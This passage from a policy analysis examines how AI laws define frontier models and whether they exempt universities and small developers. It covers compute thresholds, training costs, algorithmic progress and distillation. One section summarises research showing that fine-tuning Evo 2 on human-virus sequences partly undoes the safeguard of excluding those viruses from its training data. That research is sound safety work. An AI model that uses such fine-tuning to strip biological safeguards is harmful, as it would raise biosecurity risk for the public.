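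The Act's definition of placing a model on the market covers supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A professor who posts a small model online for colleagues is probably not engaged in commercial activity. The answer is less clear for a university that partners with a telecoms company and publishes a model for businesses to build on.

### What protects universities in California and under the federal bill

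California's SB 53 has no academic exemption. The full text in AGORA's database mentions universities in the findings and the plan for public computing, but not in the definitions or the limits on scope. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists this as a difference between California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the difference remained after the RAISE Act was amended.

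In practice, the threshold of 10^26 operations exempts California's universities, since none is known to have trained a model near it. The revenue test would do little to help a university that crossed it. Stanford's revenue is billions of dollars a year, mostly from research grants, health care, investments, gifts and tuition. If all of this counts as gross revenue, Stanford would be a large frontier developer from its first frontier model, with the same duties as OpenAI. A startup with a similar model and $50 million in revenue would be in the lighter tier. AGORA's text also sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers, so Stanford could be fined up to $1 million for a violation that would carry no fine for the startup under that section.

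The University of California could argue that it is not a "person", a word SB 53 leaves undefined. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. Stanford, as a private university, could not make that argument.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions have no academic clause either, but its size test suits universities better because it covers AI spending as well as revenue. Almost every research university meets the revenue condition and probably none meets the spending condition, so a university with a frontier model would have only the basic duties. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), used only revenue, so any university with more than $500 million in revenue would have been in the top class as soon as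 it trained a frontier model.

If the FRONTIER Act became law, New York's exemption would not protect a university such as Columbia from the federal duties. The same would be true under the rewrite that Broadband Breakfast describes, which would let New York add to those duties but not waive them.

### Three criteria and five hard cases

A legislature could define an academic developer by its institution, its purpose in making the model, or whether it keeps the model unreleased. New York mostly uses the institution, and the EU mostly uses the purpose. None of the main regimes exempts academic models simply because they are unreleased, although some duties, such as publishing a model report, begin only at deployment. The table shows whether each criterion would exempt the developer in five cases.

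| Case | Accredited university | Solely for scientific research | Model not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out that sells a model | No | No | No |
| University model that a company pays for and keeps secret | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Ai2's OLMo models | No | Doubtful | No |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Model inside a national laboratory | Usually not | Depends on the project | Yes |

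Spin-outs are in principle the easiest of these cases. Liquid AI, which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2023, is an ordinary company that raised $250 million the following year, and no criterion exempts it once it sells a model. Spin-outs are harder to classify at an earlier stage, when the founders are also professors. If they train the model on a university cluster in May and start the company in June, a test based on the type of institution exempts the training. The EU's approach handles this better because its duties begin when the company puts the model on the market, whoever trained it.

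A test based on the institution can fail when industry funds the research. Suppose a company pays a New York university $30 million to train a model, chooses the training data, and has the right to stop publication. The university is accredited and its professors may well learn something, but the company has in effect bought exempt development. American export rules offer a way to exclude such work, because they exempt only "fundamental research", meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The contract above would not qualify, because it lets the company stop publication.

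The export test favours openness, since secrecy usually suggests that research has a commercial or military purpose. This is awkward for AI, because a model whose weights are public can do more harm than one kept inside a laboratory. A legislature could treat weights separately from the findings it asks researchers to publish, but it would have to write that distinction into the law.

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a non-profit that publishes its models along with their training data and code. It does much the same work as a university department, but New York's exemption would not cover it because it is not an accredited college. Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 32B, on about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below either threshold. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, about half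 of it from Nvidia, for a project Ai2 leads with several universities. Under a test based on the type of institution, those universities would count as academic developers but Ai2 would not.

The broader definition in EU copyright law would help. It defines a research organisation as a body whose main goal is scientific research and that either is non-profit, reinvests all its profits in research, or has a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company that controls the body must not get preferential access to the results. Ai2 would probably meet this definition, but a company's in-house laboratory would not.

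Apertus shows what happens when an academic model is also a public service. ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Swiss team's model used 63% of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would have reached that threshold. The team said it had taken account of the AI Act's transparency duties, and the telecoms company Swisscom offered the model to its customers, so it would be hard to call scientific research its only purpose. A successor trained with twice the compute would exceed the threshold, and a general exemption for universities would then cover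 a model that any company in Europe could download and use.

The US government owns most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, but contractors run them. The operator of Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, is a company owned by Battelle, a non-profit contractor, and the research foundation of New York's state university system. That company is neither a college nor, in the ordinary sense, part of the government, so its status under New York's law is unclear. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory directly. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, but this exception would protect such a laboratory only if its contract contained a conflicting term. Some national laboratories also work on weapons, and few people would want an academic exemption to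 cover that work.

Combining criteria works better than using any one alone. A university or non-profit institute could be exempt while it did research it was free to publish, and lose the exemption for a particular model when it released the weights, sold access or transferred the rights. Laboratories would then be exempt during most of their work, and the duties would apply once other people could start using the model. This would not remove the risk of theft before release or address models that are dangerous at much lower levels of compute.

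### Specialised biological models

Some of the hardest cases are models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations, design enzymes and develop medicines. Many come from universities and non-profit institutes, and all known ones took far less compute to train than the leading chatbots. But a later model might help someone make a virus more transmissible or a toxin harder to detect.

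Evo 2 is among the largest. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, released it in February 2025 with Nvidia and researchers from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2 needs no academic exemption from the California and New York laws, because its training compute is about 1/45 of their threshold. It might fall outside them even with more compute. Both laws apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Evo 2 can do many things in biology, but it produces only genetic sequences.

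President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 22 times the lower figure. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which is within reach of a research grant. But the reporting requirement applied to "companies", so a non-profit like the Arc Institute could have argued that it was exempt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

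As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black, Moritz Hanke and colleagues tested this precaution by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The modified model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to recognise mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is far from designing a dangerous virus, but it suggests that anyone with the weights and some public data can partly undo the precaution.

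Besides making predictions, these models can design genomes. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues fine-tuned Evo models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The viruses cannot infect people, and skilled biologists did the laboratory work. A person without those skills would still face most of the obstacles that stopped the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

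The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. That figure alone overstates the problem, because many of the tools are harmless and need none. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked at the danger more directly. It put 13 of 57 leading tools in the category of greatest concern, and 8 of those 13 were fully open for anyone to download.

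A compute threshold for biological models is an imperfect proxy for risk, like any other, and a lower one would mainly affect academics. A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover Evo 2, along with models for crops or rare diseases that present little danger, but would miss smaller tools that do one hazardous task well. However, exempting universities and non-profits would leave out most of the developers such a rule was meant to reach.

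### How the law treats dangerous pathogens

American universities have no general exemption from federal rules on dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run together, covers several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A university that wants to possess one must register and appoint a responsible official. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, inspectors visit, and the university must report any theft, loss or release. It generally needs approval before sending a listed pathogen to another laboratory, which must also be registered.

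The government has enforced these rules against universities. Texas A&M failed to promptly report a worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella*, a listed bacterium. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed agents in 2007, and the university agreed to pay $1 million in 2008.

The program also has exemptions, but they depend on the hazard. A researcher may keep up to one gram of ricin without registering, but only one milligram of botulinum toxin, which is far more poisonous. These limits are the same for companies and universities.

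Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman compared research publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the program in 2002. They found that the number of papers and researchers grew, but that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2010). The rules may not explain all of that increase, because the government also greatly increased funding for the field after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and a sudden rise in funding often buys less research per dollar.

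The program shows that a country can bind universities to strict safety rules without ending the research, but it is a poor template for AI models in other ways. Officials can list pathogens by name because scientists know what diseases they cause. There is no agreed list of dangerous models, and a new model may have abilities its developers have not tested. A university can also lock a vial in a freezer, count it and destroy it, but once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot tell who has copies or get them back.

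The program mainly requires everyone who possesses a listed agent to register, which would make little sense for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A comparable rule for academic models would have to apply before release. It could require a university to test a biological model for hazardous abilities before publishing the weights, much as it must get approval before shipping a pathogen. Many biological models have no plausible connection to disease or toxins, and for these a short written explanation of why they are safe to publish would probably be enough.

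## How an exemption for small developers becomes a capability line

The argument from risk supports exempting less capable models, and the argument from cost supports exempting developers with little money. If only rich developers could train dangerous models, both arguments would support exempting the same startups and academic labs. An exemption based on size would then work as a capability line, even if the law didn't mention capabilities.

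### From size to capability

The reasoning has three premises:

1. A model can be dangerous only if its developer trained it with more than some amount of compute, T.
2. That much compute costs at least K dollars.
3. No developer below the law's size threshold can spend K dollars on a model.

If all three are true, no small developer has a dangerous model:

small → cannot spend K → trains below T → no dangerous model

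In this chain, being small guarantees having a harmless model, which is all that supporters of a size exemption need. The reverse does not hold, because a very rich company can also train a weak model. Exempting every harmless model would therefore exempt some of the world's largest companies, which an exemption for small firms would not.

Premise 1 is a claim about technology, and better algorithms and distillation have weakened it. Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic. Premise 3 depends on how the law measures size.

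### The cost of reaching a compute line

The cost of a training run follows from the speed and price of the chips:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per hour) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Large runs often achieve about 40% of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours, the figure given earlier.

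Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same format, and about twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. The table is based on the assumptions that every chip achieves 40% of its top speed and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a B200 for $4. Actual rents vary with demand and contract length.

| Chip and format | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
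|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $14 million | $139 million | $1.4 billion |
| B200, 16-bit | $12 million | $123 million | $1.2 billion |
| B200, 8-bit | $6 million | $62 million | $620 million |

On these assumptions, the newer chip saves little unless the developer also uses the 8-bit format. The figure in the last row is probably too low, because developers usually have more trouble keeping chips busy at that speed and usually do some of the work in 16-bit. California's law counts operations the same way at any precision, so 8-bit training makes its threshold cheaper to reach. The university that would need 26 years to reach 10^26 operations with 300 H100s would still need about 12 years with 300 B200s in 16-bit, or about 6 in 8-bit.

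Appenzeller and Perault estimate that 90% of a model's development cost can come before the final training run. At that share, a developer would need between $600 million and $1.4 billion in total to produce a model at California's threshold. The Future Society's estimate was higher, at about €2 billion. Hardly any startup or university has that much money. At 10^25 operations, by the same reasoning, the total would be about $60 million to $140 million, which a well-funded startup could raise.

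Premise 3 is weaker, because a company can count as small under these laws and still be able to pay. A company with revenue below $500 million can spend whatever its investors provide. Without selling anything, Safe Superintelligence could use its reported $3 billion to rent H100s for a single run of about 2 × 10^27 operations, twenty times California's threshold.

A test based on research spending fits the argument better. A developer that spends just under $1 billion a year on research and devotes a tenth of it to a final training run could reach about 7 × 10^25 operations on H100s, or 1.6 × 10^26 on B200s at 8-bit precision. A $1 billion spending threshold therefore roughly matches a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for now, but the same spending will buy more operations as computing becomes cheaper.

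### Four groups of developers

A compute threshold and a size threshold together divide developers into four groups. The grid below uses California's figures. Developers rarely publish their training compute or full accounts, so some placements are estimates.

| | No model above 10^26 operations | A model above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue of $500 million or less** | No frontier duties: Ai2, Mistral AI in 2025 | Basic duties: possibly Safe Superintelligence |
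| **Revenue above $500 million** | No frontier duties: IBM, ETH Zurich | All duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, probably Meta |

IBM is large but has published fairly small models. It trained Granite 3.0 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, on about 12 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. ETH Zurich is also a large organization with fairly small models if a university's whole income, in its case around 2 billion Swiss francs a year, counts as revenue.

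Mistral, a French company, probably had well under $500 million in revenue in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that Mistral used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train Mistral Large 2, a fifth of California's threshold.

If California removed its revenue test, Ai2 and Mistral would still have no frontier duties, because their models are below the compute threshold. IBM and ETH Zurich would not be affected either, and the largest companies already have every duty. Only small developers with a frontier model would gain duties. Thousands of ordinary startups are exempt because of the compute threshold, though people in the political debate usually attribute the exemption to company size.

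This is a problem for anyone who defends the size test by arguing that small developers cannot build dangerous models. If small developers cannot build frontier models at all, the top right box of the grid is empty and the size test makes no difference. If some can, the test reduces the duties of developers that its defenders assumed could not exist.

The federal FRONTIER Act is an example. Its June draft used revenue alone to decide which developers it covered. The article *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises that draft because a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could have trained frontier models without having any obligations under the Act. The July bill closed this gap, and the article estimates that the bill's highest tier contains roughly five companies.

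If the compute threshold covers harmless models, such as one from a startup that spent 10^26 operations inefficiently, a size test can spare some startups needless work, but it would spare startups with dangerous models just as much. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has reason to prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. In its comments on the draft of California's expert report, it argues that a threshold should be measurable and should correlate with the risk or benefit at issue. A company's sales are easy to measure but correlate poorly with what its model can do.

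### A dangerous startup and a harmless giant

Comparing two imaginary developers helps separate the reasons for an exemption. The first is a startup with ten employees, $2 million in revenue and a model that could help a terrorist group kill thousands of people. The second is a company with $100 billion in revenue that has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre translation model. In both cases, reliable tests have established what the model can do.

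If the reason for an exemption is low danger, a large company with a harmless model should be exempt and a startup with a powerful one should have full safety duties. If the reason is the cost of compliance, only the startup should get relief. The two reasons usually seem to support the same exemptions because the familiar small firms have harmless models and the familiar large ones have powerful models.

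Even if safeguards are expensive, few people would be willing to leave the startup's model without them. They would more likely want the government to pay for the testing, or the release to be delayed until the startup could pay. Regulating the giant might waste a few million dollars, while wrongly exempting the startup could lead to thousands of deaths. A legislature that cannot tell which models are dangerous therefore has good reason to accept some wasted effort by large companies.

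The two reasons also imply that the exemption should end at different points. If it is based on low capability, it should end as soon as a model becomes dangerous, even if the developer is still poor. If it is based on cost, it can continue until the developer grows or someone else pays for compliance, regardless of what the model can do.

The table applies the main regimes to the two cases. It includes two versions of the startup, one that used 2 × 10^24 operations and one whose investors paid for 2 × 10^26. Neither version has spent $1 billion on AI.

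| Regime | Dangerous startup, 2 × 10^24 | Dangerous startup, 2 × 10^26 | Harmless giant, 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates the model | Systemic-risk duties | The same duties, unless it shows the model poses no systemic risk |
| California and New York | None | Basic duties | All duties |
| South Korea | None | Depends on further criteria | Depends on further criteria |
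| FRONTIER Act | None | Basic duties, and possible suspension of the model | At least the large tier's duties, if its AI spending is high enough |

The EU comes closest to making capability the reason, since evidence about a model can override its compute threshold in either direction.

California's law uses a different measure for each of its two thresholds. A developer loses its full exemption when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, a proxy for capability. It leaves the lighter tier only when its revenue passes $500 million, which makes more sense as a measure of what it can afford. If tests showed that a startup's frontier model could help cause mass deaths, the startup would still have only the basic duties until the January after its revenue passed that figure. New York treats companies in much the same way. Its universities lose their exemption when they stop doing academic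 research, so they would keep it even if they found that a model was dangerous or received a large grant.

The FRONTIER Act also reserves its heavier duties for developers that pass its size tests. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model from a frontier developer of any size, but only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Until such an emergency, the bill would require the least from the small developers whose models officials know the least about. Neither the suspension power nor any other frontier duty would apply to the startup with 2 × 10^24 operations.

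California once considered explicitly exempting models with low capability. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the state's earlier bill, describes a "limited duty exemption" that a developer could claim after determining that its model lacked the capability to cause massive harm. The exemption would have been open to a large company with a harmless model but not to a startup with a dangerous one. That version of the bill would also have covered a model trained with less than 10^26 operations if its developer expected it to match a 2024 model trained with more than that. Legislators later removed the exemption, a change the essay criticizes for raising costs without improving safety.

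### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with no named author and an empty findings section. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented proposals in the company's June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi.

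The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

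Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks argued that the costs could fall on smaller firms and independent developers, while better-funded laboratories would absorb them more easily.

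Whether he is right depends on the size test, and here the June framework and the leaked draft differ. Under the framework, Anthropic (2026) would regulate a developer only if

compute > 10^25 and (AI revenue > $500 million a year or AI research > $1 billion a year)

Sacks's objection fails against this formula because a startup that meets neither size test has no duties under it, even if it trains a model with 10^27 operations. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds only large developers, such as a wealthy company whose best model resembles Llama 3.1 405B. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies the framework would cover.

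Anthropic justifies its thresholds with the argument from size to capability. The framework says it covers models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", and presents the financial tests as a way to reach very large developers, given what it currently takes to train a potentially dangerous model. Anthropic also says that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, which would weaken premise 1, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Until the framework includes one, the dangerous startup has no duties under it at either level of compute.

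Sacks has a better case against the leaked draft. It defines a frontier developer as anyone of any size in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations. Rijo also describes two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test, which presumably marks the upper tier. The revenue test does so in California, and Baker Botts says the draft borrows from that state's laws. The table compares the two versions with California's law.

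| Developer | California SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations | None | None | Frontier developer |
| Mistral, on the estimates above | None | None, unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Frontier developer, if US commerce brings it within reach |
| Startup that lightly fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B | None | None | Possibly a frontier developer |
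| OpenAI | All duties | All duties | Upper tier |

Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley depends most on startups that fine-tune existing models. Few startups will spend $6 million to $14 million on one training run, but many adapt models published by others. The draft counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning" or other material modification. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so every modified copy is above the line. A startup could argue that it did not train the model in the relevant sense, which is also unclear in the FRONTIER Act. If courts rejected that argument, the draft could cover companies that had spent only a few thousand dollars on computing.

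The burden on these companies would depend on the duties attached to the lower tier. If that tier followed California's pattern, they would mainly have to publish short model reports and tell the government about serious incidents. The draft also requires outside evaluations every 180 days. By The Future Society's figures, two evaluations a year would cost at least €200,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of the computing cost of a 10^25 run. A startup that trained its own model could bear that, but it is far more than a typical fine-tuning job costs, and it would be a poor use of money if the fine-tuning had added no new ability.

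The power to block models may extend to small developers. A court deciding whether to suspend a model would have to weigh the harm to "the frontier developer", according to the wording quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). If the draft's definition of that term applies here, the power has no revenue threshold. Applying the power to small developers is easier to defend than requiring routine evaluations of every startup, because an order would require an imminent risk of catastrophe and would not burden other small developers.

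Sacks's comparison with leading models doesn't establish that 10^25 is too low. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute used for leading models can still be dangerous, so he would also need evidence that models in this range are harmless. Anthropic's framework offers no test results to show that danger begins near 10^25 operations. If it does begin there, it is hard to explain why the framework's "and" rule exempts every small developer above that line.

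Most of the other critics thought the draft too weak. In comments collected in thezvi, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had argued alongside Dean Ball for regulating the largest developers, called it "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways. Cimino responded to four criticisms, about state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents. None of the four was about startups or the compute threshold. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

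Before the leak, Anthropic had addressed the worry about startups while promoting tougher state laws. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," referring to one that included $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED's reporter replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, because competitive frontier models now cost billions of dollars. Both may be right, because a company that can meet such a threshold is a startup only in that it is young and funded by investors.

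*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* objects to the June framework on different grounds. It accepts that the threshold spares small labs, but argues that large companies benefit when the law requires anyone deploying a frontier model to have the kind of safety department they already have. A startup could experiment freely at a small scale, then face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. That is a reason to phase duties in gradually, whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

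Congress could address most of Sacks's objection without raising the threshold. It could count only the compute a developer itself used, with a separate test for substantial fine-tuning, and limit the lower tier to inexpensive duties. Startups that adapt other companies' models would then usually have no duties, while a small developer that trained its own model above 10^25 operations would at least have to report what it had built.

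## Small developers with highly capable models

Exempting small developers through a compute threshold is safe only while dangerous models remain expensive to train. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops in 2023 on how to define frontier AI, noted that such a threshold would automatically exempt smaller developers, because the largest models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They also warned that new methods might use less compute or use it differently. Developers have since found methods of both kinds, and a startup can also build on a strong model that another company has published.

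### How fast training gets cheaper

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C = C₀ ÷ g^t

after t years. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to 16 or more, partly because researchers measure different things.

The figure of about 3 comes mainly from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts, and fitted an equation that separated the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, so g is about 2.8. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3.

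*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, and another group of researchers estimated about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because the first figure is a guess and the second is based on the cost of running models, not training them.

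The estimate of about 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to give each of 179 models a single capability score S, and related it to training compute F:

S = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in score from more compute, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the different sizes within each generation in the same way. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

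That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50.

Estimates are higher for developers who are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, measures how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls after a model first reaches it. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year. The author expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

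This measure is the most relevant to exemptions, because a startup that copies an existing capability knows it can be done and often roughly how. But the measure may overstate the fall in required compute, because later developers are more likely to tune their models to the benchmarks, and the first model to reach a score may have used more compute than necessary. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

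| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

Even if chips stayed at the prices used earlier, a training run that costs $139 million today would cost about $15 million in two years at the lowest rate and $4 million at the middle rate. A well-funded startup could pay either amount.

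Gains from algorithmic progress may not reach all developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that they depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year, but for training runs of 10^16 operations it may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. A startup that spends millions on training would therefore benefit more than a university group with four chips. Much of the gain at large scale came from the switch to the transformer, so it is uncertain whether the trend will continue smoothly.

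Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms. A small developer can read about an algorithm in a published paper, but it has to buy, collect or generate good data.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that even at the rate of 3, a government that wants to detect training to a fixed level of capability has to monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start.

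### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

Developers once improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text. Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was an early sign that a small model could match a large one. OpenAI had trained it to reason step by step. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time and did not reason in this way. Ho and colleagues score o1-mini at 2.16 on its high setting and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a small difference given that the leading models were improving by 0.55 a year. The scores somewhat overstate o1-mini's relative ability, because the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and small models tend to know fewer facts.

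Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave a better return at the time. It expected later models to use more compute again. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of California's threshold. OpenAI still added biological safeguards to the reasoning version as a precaution. OpenAI would be covered if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but a startup whose only model matched GPT-5 in capability and training compute would have no frontier duties in California.

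By 2026 some developers were improving models without changing the original training. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on text. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes after a model's release.

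Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this change threatened the EU's threshold. He doubted that "cumulative compute" in the AI Act could cover reasoning models unless regulators stretched the term quite far. This doubt now seems overstated. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before release, and California's SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed California's threshold.

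His broader point is more convincing. Regulators could once roughly predict a model's capability from its training compute. If reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than initial training does, two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability, and total compute no longer ranks models reliably.

Neither law counts the compute used to run a finished model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that models, which could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, generally got further through the network with more tokens. The user decides how many tokens to pay for, often long after the developer has finished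 training.

Adding this compute to the legal total would hardly help. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. An attempt with 100 million tokens, on a model with 40 billion active parameters, therefore takes about

2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^18 operations

More than 12 million such attempts would fit within California's threshold. A single attacker could get far more out of a model without noticeably changing the count.

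### Learning from a larger model

A small developer can also use distillation to obtain abilities that a larger one paid to develop. It trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, as DeepSeek did to make its cheap Llama-based model. This takes little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which would cost roughly $1,000 at the chip prices above. The developer still needs a good model to start from, but it can download one.

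DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation therefore preserved most of R1's performance on this test at 32 billion parameters, but little of it at 1.5 billion.

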